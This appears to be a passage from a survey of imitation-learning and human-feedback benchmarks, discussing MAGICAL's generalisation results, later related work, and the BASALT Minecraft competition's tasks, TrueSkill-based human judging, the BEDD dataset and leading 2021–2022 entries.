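Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task, showing several ways of doing it, and used ten in each training run. They trained each method five times per task, then ran each policy for 100 episodes on every variant without further training. The main methods were behavioural cloning and GAIL, which rewards an agent for being hard to tell apart from the demonstrator. Both used data augmentation (training on slightly altered copies of the images) and a camera that followed the robot.

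The table shows average scores across tasks. The first five columns are the published averages, and the last three are calculated from the published scores for individual tasks. Each indented name describes one change to the method above it.

| Method | Demonstration | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape | CountPlus | Dynamics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
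| – no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| – fixed camera | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| – multi-task | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| – no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| – fixed camera | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
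| – multi-task | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

These averages mix failure to learn the task in the original scene with failure to carry it into a changed one. Toyer and colleagues wanted existing methods to be able to solve every demonstration variant, so that the difficulty would lie in the changed scenes. But in MakeLine and the two clustering tasks, behavioural cloning and GAIL scored between 0.12 and 0.48 even in the original scene, so their low scores in the test variants are weak evidence of whether they learned the intended task.

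The other five tasks are easier to interpret because GAIL scored at least 0.94 on each of their demonstration variants. It also scored at least 0.92 on Dynamics and 0.93 on Shape wherever those variants applied. On Colour it scored between 0.23 and 0.78. On Layout it scored 0.71 in MoveToRegion, where the robot only has to drive to a rectangle, but no more than 0.32 in the others. So an agent could do almost perfectly in the original scene and still do poorly when the same objects were moved.

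In FixColour, GAIL's score fell from 0.99 to 0.25 when the colours changed. Toyer and colleagues saw that the agent drove forward in a similar arc wherever it started, which in the original scene happened to push out the mismatched block. Even the 0.25 may be partly luck, because an agent that always empties the same region will still succeed whenever the mismatched block is there.

Changes of colour hurt performance more than changes of shape in several tasks, which surprised Toyer and colleagues. Some agents froze or drove the wrong way when they met a block of a new colour. They may have learned "push the red block", or they may have failed to recognise a yellow patch as a block. Both faults produce the same score. To tell them apart, an experimenter could put a red block and a yellow one in the same scene and see whether the agent chooses between them or ignores the yellow one as if it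 were floor.

Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, an older method that matches average features of the demonstrator's behaviour. It learned almost nothing on seven of the eight tasks and scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on every variant of them. The method did receive demonstrations, so this isn't a true no-feedback baseline, but the scores suggest that an agent seldom succeeds by chance in this world. In Hopper, by comparison, an agent trained on a constant reward had earned more than a quarter of the expert's score.

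### Augmentation, camera and practice on other tasks

For behavioural cloning, augmentation raised the average score on Jitter from 0.37 to 0.56, and in FindDupe it doubled the score from 0.38 to 0.76. Almost all of the benefit came from shifting the images by up to 5 per cent and rotating them by up to 5 degrees, which gave the policy practice with small displacements like those in the test. Augmentation hardly helped with Layout, where the average went from 0.12 to 0.14. The agent can't learn from small image shifts what to do when the block is on the other side of the robot.

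The colour changes applied to the training images were too small to help much with the Colour variant. They rotated each hue by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, which is far too little to turn a red block yellow. In MoveToRegion, behavioural cloning even scored higher on Colour without any augmentation (0.75) than with it (0.60). GAIL struggled to learn the task at all without augmentation, and its average score in the demonstration variant fell from 0.72 to 0.44.

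The choice of camera had larger and less uniform effects. With a camera that follows the robot, a goal region to the robot's left looks the same wherever it is in the room. Agents trained with this camera on MoveToRegion tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive towards it, which also works when the region has moved. Agents trained with a fixed camera often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner. GAIL's Layout score on this task was 0.71 with the moving camera and 0.08 with the fixed one.

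On Colour, the result was reversed, with scores of 0.40 for the moving camera and 0.95 for the fixed one. The most likely explanation is that the fixed-camera agent had memorised the region's position, as its failure on Layout suggests. The Colour variant doesn't move the region, so such an agent can ignore what the region looks like. The high Colour score would then be a sign that the agent had learned less about the task, which is visible only because MAGICAL tests position and colour separately. On All, where both change, the fixed-camera agent scored 0.10.

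Multi-task training was supposed to provide background knowledge, for example that blocks come in different colours. One network learned all eight tasks from ten demonstrations each. The tasks shared every layer except the last, so the network did not have to infer which task it was doing. With behavioural cloning, multi-task training raised the demonstration score in FixColour from 0.62 to 0.76. But it lowered the Colour score from 0.96 to 0.73 in MoveToCorner and from 0.60 to 0.31 in FindDupe, even though the training data included more colours. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to tell the tasks apart.

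Another possible cause is too little training on each task. The multi-task runs kept the single-task training settings and divided each batch evenly among the tasks, so each task received about an eighth of the training it had in a run of its own. That might explain why multi-task GAIL did badly even in the original scenes, where it scored 0.31 on MoveToCorner, compared with 0.99 for single-task GAIL. A fair test of background knowledge would give each task as much training as it had alone and add training on the other tasks.

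All these tests used the policy that came out of training. MAGICAL also lets an experimenter train a new policy in the changed scene using a reward learned in the original one, but none of the experiments did this, so they don't show how well a learned reward would transfer.

### Whose assumptions count as correct

Every demonstration of a task starts from the same scene. If the block in that scene is red, no number of demonstrations can distinguish "push the red block" from "push any block", so the choice depends on the learner's prior. A person might give "any block" a prior probability of 0.95, because people seldom care about the colour of something they are only moving out of the way. MAGICAL counts "push any block" as the correct answer.

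Toyer and colleagues deliberately chose scenes that rule out obvious misreadings and from which a human observer should be able to infer the goal well enough to solve the test variants. In MatchRegions, for instance, the demonstrator leaves some blocks outside the region, so the task can't be to push in every block. But if the region and the chosen blocks are both blue, "push in the blue blocks" fits the demonstrations as well as "push in the blocks that match the region's colour". Most people would suspect that the match was deliberate. GAIL's score on this task fell from 0.94 to 0.31 when the colours changed.

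The benchmark therefore measures how far a learner shares human assumptions, as well as how well it uses the demonstrations. It is reasonable to want a household robot to share them, because its owner will not list everything that doesn't matter. Toyer and colleagues cite evidence that 14-month-old infants can imitate what they have seen done with an object even when its colour or shape changes or the room looks different. But the paper reports no experiment in which people watched the MAGICAL demonstrations and then attempted the variants, so how much people agree about the eight goals is still a matter of the designers' judgement.

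A low score therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake in reasoning. The networks in these experiments had trained only on this world of blocks, so nothing had taught them what people usually care about. Villin and colleagues' work on choosing environments suggests that demonstrating the task in several scenes could help. MAGICAL doesn't allow this, and Toyer and colleagues expected a successful learner to need some source of information beyond demonstrations of a single task. They acknowledge that a robot would have an easier time if it could ask its owner about the yellow block, but imitation learning doesn't allow questions.

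The eight tasks are a weaker test of whether a learner can tell apart different goals in the same scene. Someone who knew the suite could often name the task from the opening image, since only MoveToRegion has no blocks and only MoveToCorner has just one. The exceptions are ClusterColour and ClusterShape, which both begin with a mix of coloured shapes, so the demonstrations have to show whether to group them by colour or by shape. They would be the suite's best test of task inference if the learners could do them, but GAIL scored 0.12 on ClusterColour and 0.44 on ClusterShape in the original scenes, and at most 0.02 on each when the colours changed.

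Scores this low also make it hard to rank the methods. One of the reviews that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published for *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) asked for a much fuller account of how the benchmark reveals differences between algorithms. Jitter and Colour do separate the methods, but Layout and CountPlus mostly show that none of them works.

### Results since 2020

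Later results on the original suite are scarce. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed ones in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, using MoveToRegion, MoveToCorner and MatchRegions. They first trained a network on a side exercise, such as reconstructing an image or predicting the next one, and then trained it to imitate. For the side exercise, they added 150,000 steps of random driving in the demonstration variant, which are easy to collect because they require no demonstrator.

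They compared five such exercises with behavioural cloning that used augmentation alone. In MoveToRegion, the exercises raised the Colour score from 0.54 to between 0.97 and 1.00, though cloning without augmentation reached 0.84. In MatchRegions, they raised it from 0.53 to between 0.66 and 0.71. The random driving contained no new colours, so the gain must have come from processing the old ones better.

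The exercises did not help with larger changes. In MatchRegions, the scores for Layout, CountPlus and All stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 whichever exercise was used. In MoveToRegion, the Layout score fell from 0.64 to between 0.44 and 0.52. Across ten tasks from three benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that exercises of this kind added little to well-tuned augmentation. Their experiments support the earlier distinction between learning to recognize an object whose appearance has changed and learning what to do when the scene requires different actions.

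In *XIRL* (2021), other researchers adapted the world of blocks into X-MAGICAL, in which robots of different shapes learn from one another's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023) describes it as having four robot bodies and a single task, sweeping three pieces of debris into a goal zone. A robot with a short stick has to sweep differently from one with a long stick, so the suite tests whether a goal learned from one body can be transferred to another. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) adds a change of scene by training a reward in one version of the environment and using it in another. Because X-MAGICAL has only one task, it cannot test whether the learner picked the right one.

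In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) make the same complaint that motivated MAGICAL, that imitation benchmarks often vary too little between training and test. They list Ant, Humanoid and the Atari games among the most common benchmarks. Their benchmark, Labyrinth, generates mazes and never tests the agent on a maze used for training. It gives the agent more help than MAGICAL does, because the agent can see demonstrations in many mazes. A coloured tile marks the goal in each maze, so the agent mainly has to learn how to reach it.

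A learner can also bring human assumptions with it. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, start from one to three demonstrations and proceed as follows:

1. A vision-language model proposes several short computer programs, each of which describes a task that the person may have had in mind.
2. A planning program estimates how sensible the demonstrated behaviour would have been if that were the task.
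3. The vision-language model sees the results and proposes better candidates.
4. The robot applies the best candidate to the new scene and plans its movements from scratch.

This approximates Bayes' rule, with the vision-language model as the prior. The second step also favours specific explanations. If the task were "move the block anywhere", it would be a coincidence that every demonstration ended in the same corner, so "move it to the corner" gets the better score. On a real robot arm, the method's success rate was higher than that of a vision-language model planning without this check, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. The planner can already pick up, move and place things, so the demonstrations only have to show what the person wants done.

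## BASALT: four Minecraft tasks judged by people

BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) consists of four tasks in the video game Minecraft that are hard to score automatically, so people watch videos of the agents and decide which did better. MAGICAL scores an agent with a program that checks where the blocks end up, which works for pushing a block into a corner, but it is much harder to write a program that recognises a house in the style of the surrounding village. Shah and colleagues launched BASALT as a competition at NeurIPS in 2021, and a second round followed in 2022.

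### A world with many goals

Minecraft takes place in a landscape made of cubes of materials such as soil, stone and wood. Players can break off most of the cubes and place them elsewhere. The landscape also contains animals, villages, caves and monsters. Some players build castles, while others farm, explore or fight. The game generates each world from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same world, and a new seed gives one that neither the agent nor its designers have seen.

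Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft mainly for this variety. In Pong, a player can do little except return the ball, but a player standing in a Minecraft field might reasonably want to do many different things, and an agent can't tell which from the field alone. The constant reward that earned about 1,000 points on Hopper would at best teach a Minecraft agent to stay alive, which isn't enough to complete a task such as making a waterfall.

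Another reason the designers chose Minecraft is that its tasks build on one another. A player needs wood to make tools and tools to dig stone, so there are many harder tasks to use later. The game also contains things that people recognise at once but a program can't easily identify. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they used such concepts to recreate a common real-world situation, in which nobody uses a reward function because it is too hard to write down. In the long run, they hoped for agents that could join a public Minecraft server, work out what the other players were building and help them while respecting local customs.

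The 2021 proposal also gives three broader reasons for studying how machines learn from people. First, many useful tasks, such as summarising an article well, have no formal definition of success. Second, a law can't simply require a recommender system to be "beneficial", because nobody knows how to define the word precisely, but it could require companies to train the system on what a reasonable person would call beneficial. Third, a very capable system with a wrongly specified objective could cause a catastrophe. These reasons would support any good benchmark of learning from people, in Minecraft or elsewhere.

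### The four tasks

A short description in English defines each task. The table follows the current documentation of MineRL, the software that connects agents to the game.

| Task | What the agent should do | Starting place and items | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it | Plains; nothing | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall, then take a picture of it from a good position | Steep hills; a bucket of water, stone and two tools | 5 minutes |
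| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate next to a house and get at least two animals of one kind into it | Village; fences, gates and animal food | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style in a suitable place, then turn around slowly to show it | Village; 30 kinds of material and tool | 12 minutes |

In both village tasks, the agent must not harm the village, for example by damaging a house or taking animals from an existing pen. The new house should not exactly copy its neighbours, because the organisers preferred slight differences within the same style.

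Minecraft has no camera, so the agent takes a picture by ending the episode, and the last frame it sees counts as the photograph. In 2021 the agent ended an episode by throwing a snowball, and later by pressing the Escape key. The agent also has to decide when it has finished in the other tasks.

The agent acts 20 times a second and sees roughly what a human player would see. At first it received an image of 64 by 64 pixels and, in every task except FindCave, additional information such as the items it was carrying. Version 1.0 of MineRL enlarged the image to 640 by 360 pixels and removed the list of items. It also removed the ready-made actions for crafting, so the agent has to move a mouse pointer around the crafting menu as a person does.

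### Any method, but no reading of the simulator

Participants could use almost any method, including reward functions and rules they wrote by hand, because Shah and colleagues reasoned that the real world doesn't restrict how people build AI systems. However, participants could not extract hidden information from the simulator. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, gives the distance to the nearest tree and a list of all the blocks around the agent as examples. A robot in a real village would have to work these out from what it sees.

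The ban also applied during training. A team could not use the simulator's internal data to check whether the agent was in a village and reward it for being there, even if the finished agent used only images. To enforce this, the organisers read the training code of the best entries and used it to retrain the agents. All four agents together could use at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. Contractors gave the feedback during retraining, so each team had to supply instructions that people outside the team could follow.

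If reward functions for these tasks are as hard to write as the benchmark's designers believe, there is no need to forbid them. But this freedom makes a high score harder to interpret. A programmer who has read the task description can write a rule such as "stop when the picture looks like a cave", and the agent benefits from the programmer's understanding of the task without having learned it from human feedback. Several of the most successful teams relied partly on such rules. The score therefore measures the combined work of a system's designers and their learning algorithm. To isolate the contribution of human feedback, a researcher would have to run the same system without it.

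### What the agent has to infer

In BASALT, designers know the tasks in advance and train a separate agent for each one, so the waterfall agent never has to work out whether the person wants a waterfall or an animal pen. Even an agent that had to choose among the four tasks could often identify the right one from its starting items, because only one task provides a bucket of water and only one provides fences and animal food. Although Minecraft allows an enormous range of goals, BASALT doesn't test whether an agent can choose between them.

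The learner still has to learn what counts as doing the task well. This is realistic, since someone who builds a cleaning robot also knows in advance that it should clean. The hard part is conveying everything else the owner cares about. In MakeWaterfall, the learner must learn from recordings or judgements that it should make its own waterfall, that some places are better than others, and that the picture should show the waterfall from a good angle.

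The organisers trained their first example agent by behavioural cloning. It learned to walk towards waterfalls but seldom made one. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because pouring water makes up a tiny fraction of the actions in the demonstrations, so the agent rarely predicted it. The agent also had no memory, so it could not know whether a waterfall in front of it was natural or its own. Its behaviour would also fit an agent that had learned the task "go and look at a waterfall", though Shah and colleagues' explanation is simpler. As with MAGICAL's agents that froze in front of a yellow block, the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the goal or lacked a skill.

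Prohibitions are harder to learn from demonstrations. Players in the cave task were told not to dig down from the surface, but their recordings only show them walking. The recordings would look the same if digging were allowed but took too long. An agent that copies the players will probably not dig. An agent that infers a reward for being underground, and then looks for the fastest way to earn it, may well dig. A person comparing a clip of digging with a clip of walking could correct this mistake with one answer.

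### From paired videos to a score

The judging turns many small decisions into one ranking.

1. The organisers run every agent in worlds that were not part of its training and record videos.
2. A judge reads the task description and looks at examples of how good particular attempts are.
3. The judge watches two agents attempt the same task in the same world and picks the better one, or calls a draw.
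4. A rating system called TrueSkill updates the agents' ratings. The software then chooses another pair whose comparison should be especially informative.
5. The process continues until the ranking is reasonably stable, which took thousands of comparisons in 2021.

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) explain in *BEDD*, a later paper on the same tasks, why the judges compare agents instead of grading them one at a time. It is easier to say which of two attempts is better than to decide how many points half an animal pen deserves. Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to Elo, the rating system used in chess, because TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain each rating is.

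TrueSkill gives each agent an estimate of its skill, m, and an uncertainty, d. If we leave draws aside, the probability that a judge prefers agent A to agent B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(2c² + d_A² + d_B²))

c is how much an agent's performance varies from one attempt to the next, and Φ converts the fraction into a probability using the bell curve, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. Suppose A has a rating of 27 and B has 25, both with an uncertainty of 0.7, and c has its usual value of 4.17. The fraction is then 2/5.98, or 0.33, so A should win 63 per cent of the time. If A wins, its rating rises and B's falls. The change is larger if the outcome was surprising or the ratings were uncertain. A draw moves the two ratings closer together.

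Only differences between ratings matter, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so a rating is meaningful only within the group of agents the judges compared. Shah and colleagues warn that scores from different years can't easily be compared.

### Why the organisers divided by at least 1

To find an overall winner, the organisers had to combine the ratings from four tasks. The usual way is to convert a rating x into

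(x − μ) / σ

where μ is the average rating of all the agents on that task and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the ratings spread around the average. This keeps a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the total. But if every agent does about equally well, σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones. Shah and colleagues therefore used

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

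which divides by σ or by 1, whichever is larger. An invented example with three teams and two tasks shows the effect. The last two columns give each team's average over both tasks.

| Team | Cave rating | House rating | Average, dividing by σ | Average, dividing by max(σ, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 24.8 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| B | 24 | 25.0 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| C | 23 | 25.2 | 0.15 | −0.36 |

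Team A is far better than the other two at finding caves, where the ratings have a standard deviation (σ) of 2.16. None of the three teams can really build a house, and their house ratings differ by at most 0.4, with a σ of 0.16. Dividing by σ turns team C's lead of 0.2 over the average house rating into 1.22 points, which is enough to put it first overall. With the organisers' formula, the lead stays at 0.2 and team C comes last.

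This correction mattered in the real competition. On BuildVillageHouse in 2021, only 0.30 points separated the best of the eleven agents on the leaderboard from the worst, while the typical uncertainty of a single rating was about 0.7. Ordinary division by σ would have magnified these differences about elevenfold, and using it to recalculate the published scores for all four tasks would move the winning team from first place to fourth. The correction also gives little weight to a task on which nobody makes much progress, which seems right when the judges can hardly tell the agents apart.

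Even with the correction, the order of the top teams was uncertain. The first three had overall scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an average of four ratings has an uncertainty of up to about 0.35, which is much larger than the gaps between these teams. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that another round of judging might have changed the order.

### How reliable the judges were

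In 2021, judges called a draw in 80 per cent of comparisons. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rate in 2022 was between 27 and 44 per cent, depending on the task. Draws were rarest for the cave task and most common for the two village tasks. When 80 per cent of answers are draws, it takes five answers on average to get one that favours either agent, compared with 1.6 at the overall 2022 rate of 37 per cent.

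Part of the change probably reflects better agents. Teams in 2022 could start from a network that already knew how to move around in Minecraft, and the results differed more visibly. The judges also changed, from a small pool of contractors in 2021 to workers recruited in 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Milani and colleagues say that this may explain the difference. The 2022 comparisons also included two human experts and an agent that acted at random, which were presumably easy to tell apart from the rest.

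Fewer draws do not necessarily mean better judgements, because a careless judge who always clicks "left" never calls a draw. To guard against careless judges, the 2022 organisers required workers to have completed at least 10,000 tasks, with 99 per cent accepted, and to pass a short test on Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt the player. Workers also had to justify every choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers used these texts to find duplicate and irrelevant answers, and discarded 417 responses, about 12 per cent of the total. Showing the same pair of videos to several people and counting how often they agree would test reliability more directly.

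Judges can also agree with one another and still be biased, by overlooking something important or giving too much weight to something trivial. Shah and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem for a competition, because the participants' job is to satisfy the judges. Bias matters more if we want to conclude that an agent has learned what people care about. The judges see only what appears in the video, so an agent that damages a house off camera may escape the penalty.

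Shah and colleagues call a score replicable if repeating the evaluation gives exactly the same number, and reproducible if it gives a similar one. A researcher can hope for replicable scores when the reward is programmed and the random choices are fixed. Scores from human judges can realistically only be reproducible, since different people won't answer every question alike. The videos they judge can still be replicated if the agent's training can, and more comparisons make the final ratings more stable.

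### The cost of having no reward function

Human judgement is slow and expensive. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari and robot experiments, contractors took a few seconds to compare two clips, but a BASALT comparison took about five minutes on average in 2022. Shah and colleagues had estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission. Judging in 2022 cost $14,849 in total, partly because the organisers paid for 15 minutes per answer. Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant to support the competition.

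Human judging was expensive, so teams could not get a reliable score while developing their agents. In 2021, the organisers asked participants and website visitors to provide comparisons for a public leaderboard, and offered a lottery as an incentive. They received too few comparisons, and the paid judges' final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard. Shah and colleagues think the lack of a reliable score may have discouraged people from taking part. BASALT received 271 submissions that year, while MineRL Diamond, a related competition with a programmed reward for obtaining a diamond, received 1,190.

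The same difficulty also has an advantage, because a BASALT team has no hidden reward to tune its method against, as the experimenters in B-Pref do. The team can practise on other Minecraft tasks that have a reward, and even simulate human answers there, but for the four real tasks it has to ask people or judge the videos itself.

### BEDD, a permanent set of opponents

Milani and colleagues published the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD) so that researchers could test new agents after the competition. It contains the judges' comparisons from 2022 and recordings of people doing the tasks.

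| Task | Videos | Hours | Average length of an episode | Episodes ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 1 min 0 s | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 97 | 1 min 24 s | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 89 | 1 min 59 s | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 85 | 6 min 31 s | 92% |
| All | 13,928 | 361 | 1 min 39 s | 95% |

The 2021 competition had provided only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task. For the new recordings, the organisers hired 20 experienced players at $20 an hour and recorded some episodes themselves. They counted an episode as a success if the player ended it deliberately, instead of dying or running out of time. This measure is rough, and one episode counts as a success even though the player pressed Escape less than two seconds after starting, apparently by mistake. In 67 other episodes, a player found a cave but kept exploring instead of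 stopping. Milani and colleagues estimate that such oddities make up less than 1 per cent of the data, and they published examples so that others can remove them.

The other part of BEDD consists of 3,049 comparisons, on which 65 workers spent 273 hours. They compared 17 agents: entries from 13 teams, a behavioural cloning baseline, the random agent and the two human experts. The workers also answered more specific questions, such as which house better matched the village or which player seemed more human. These answers can show why an agent wins or loses. For example, one agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human experts, but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. A programmed check for a waterfall, like the checks in some larger Minecraft collections, would have missed these differences.

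A researcher can add a new agent to the leaderboard as follows.

1. Run the agent in the worlds set aside for testing. BEDD lists 11 seeds for each task.
2. Pair its videos with stored videos of the 17 reference agents in the same worlds.
3. Ask human judges to compare them, using the published web form.
4. Combine the new answers with the 3,049 old ones and calculate the TrueSkill ratings again.

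The new agent's rating starts with a large uncertainty, so it moves quickly at first, while the established ratings hardly change. The researcher pays only for comparisons that involve the new agent. Researchers must leave the environments unmodified and give the agent only images, though they may read other information from the environment while developing the agent. They may simplify the controls if all the methods in a comparison use the same simplifications.

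This solves much of the problem of comparing agents from different years, because the opponents stay the same. But the new judges may have different standards or call more draws than those of 2022, and the test worlds are now public, so a developer could tune an agent to them. The reference group also has a large gap between the best program, with an average score of 0.73, and the two human experts, with 2.17 and 2.43. An agent in this gap would beat nearly all the programs and lose to both people, so its position within the gap would be hard to estimate. Adding new agents to the reference group as they appear would gradually fill the gap.

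Milani and colleagues also hope that others will use the stored judgements to train a program that predicts which video people would prefer. This would give developers the quick feedback that the 2021 teams lacked, though the rules still require people for the final evaluation. Such a program would be a learned reward model and, like the Atari reward models of Ibarz and colleagues, could be unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour. The 3,049 comparisons cover only 17 agents, so a new agent could easily behave in ways none of the judges had seen.

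## Results on the BASALT tasks, 2021 to 2026

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the first BASALT competition, in 2021. According to Shah and colleagues, only about five teams used their own method, while the rest adapted the organisers' example, a behavioural cloning agent. The table shows the top four teams, the example agent and the team that came last. The scores are the judges' ratings after the organisers' correction, so an average agent scores 0 on each task.

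| Team | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Example agent | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.05 |

Each of the top three teams was best at a different task, and KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL.

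No team made much progress on the house-building task, where the overall winner scored −0.06, close to the example agent's −0.12. Even on the cave-finding task, which the organisers intended to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

The rules allowed ten hours of human feedback during training, but none of the top teams used any. The 2021 results therefore mostly show what agents can learn from recorded demonstrations, with varying amounts of help from the programmers.

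### KAIROS: scripts with learned parts

KAIROS built its agents around a state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of stages, such as "look for a place" and "build", according to rules written in advance. The rules relied on several parts:

1. A neural network sorted each camera image into one of twelve classes, such as images with caves, animals or water. It learned from about 82,000 images that people had labelled.
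2. A second program estimated the agent's position from its own actions. It knew that each step lasts 0.05 seconds and that a Minecraft player walks at about 4.3 metres per second.
3. A navigation network, trained by imitation, steered the agent to a good place for a waterfall, pen or house. The team had removed every action except movement from its training data.
4. Hand-written scripts did most of the rest. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the episode once the image network was confident that the agent was inside a cave.

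The organisers' example agent had seldom poured the water, whereas a script can do it every time. The team built in the goal of making a waterfall, but the navigation network still had to learn from the players where to put it.

Judges compared videos in the same way to award a separate prize for the most human-like behaviour. KAIROS won this prize too, although it had not learned most of its behaviour from people.

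### Obsidian: a reward inside the policy

Obsidian used IQ-Learn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains one network instead of alternating between a reward and a policy. The network learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The policy and the reward both follow from it:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

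Here V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all actions b, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent on a ledge can pour water, with a Q-value of 5, or walk on, with a Q-value of 4. It pours with probability exp(5)/(exp(5) + exp(4)), or 0.73. If both actions lead to situations with a value of 4 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 5 − 3.96 = 1.04 for pouring and 0.04 for walking on. Training raises the implied reward of the players' steps while holding down the value of situations in general.

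The network also had a memory, which the example agent lacked. The memory helped with swimming, where the agent has to repeat the same action many times. The agent learned to stay near the waterfall it had made and end the episode instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues describe this as a major difference between success and failure on that task.

Among the top three, Obsidian gives the clearest evidence of learning from demonstrations. The team used no extra labels and applied the same method to every task, although it adjusted the network size, memory length and training time. It also set a confidence threshold for ending an episode, because the agent tended to stop too early. The competition judged only the agent's behaviour, so it did not test whether the implied reward would be useful for training another agent.

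### An accurate reward model that did not help

NotYourRL started from the method that Ibarz and colleagues had used on Atari, which combines demonstrations with a reward model learned from comparisons. The team ran out of time to collect human judgements, so a program labelled the pairs of clips by three rules:

- A clip of a human player is better than a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent is better than a clip of random actions.
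- A clip from later in an episode is better than one from earlier.

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 per cent accuracy on all four tasks, but training agents on its rewards did not visibly improve their behaviour. NotYourRL's final entry was the network it had trained by imitation, without the reward model, so its third place is not evidence that the learned reward helped.

The team attributes this to good and bad clips that were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. For instance, a network can often recognise a human player from smooth camera movements without detecting whether there is an animal in the pen. If 60 per cent of the pairs set a human clip against an agent clip, a network that always recognises the human and chooses at random on the other pairs would be right 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of the time. It would reward an agent for moving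 like a person, regardless of what the person was trying to do.

Another weakness of the rule about later clips is that it assumes most of the reward comes towards the end of an episode. This is reasonable for a player who finishes a house, but if an agent walks into a lake and stays there, the rule still marks its later clips as better than its earlier ones.

The team expected real human feedback to make the reward model more useful. This is plausible, since a person could compare two clips of the agent and prefer the one in which it leads a cow towards the fence, but none of the top three teams tested it. The result is a reason not to judge reward models by accuracy alone, because a model can predict most comparisons correctly and still miss distinctions that an agent needs.

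In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) also used automatic preferences, but on a simpler Minecraft task, chopping trees, which has a programmed reward of 1 for each log. The agent always started in the same place, could collect at most four logs and had 25 demonstrations to learn from. They trained a reward model to score every human clip above every agent clip, and trained the agent on this learned reward together with the demonstrations. In its best episode, the agent collected all four logs, as the human players did.

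Over the whole of training, though, a simpler method called SQIL collected 13.8 per cent more logs per episode. SQIL learns no reward model and gives a reward of 1 to every step by a human and 0 to every step by the agent. Both methods collected more than twice as many logs as an agent trained on the true reward without demonstrations, so the demonstrations helped. The experiment does not show that the reward model learned anything from them beyond rewarding the agent for acting like the players. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that the reward model's constantly changing rewards may have made learning less stable.

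### 2022: agents that could already play

In 2022 the organisers gave every team VPT (Video PreTraining), a network from OpenAI that could already move around in Minecraft. OpenAI had paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their key presses and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a separate network to infer which actions a player took between one image and the next. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, and OpenAI trained VPT on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

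VPT supplies skills such as walking, swimming and chopping wood, which every BASALT agent in 2021 had to learn from a small number of demonstrations. In 2022 the demonstrations could therefore be used mainly to teach what each task required. Milani and colleagues report that all the 2022 solutions could navigate the world. They differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

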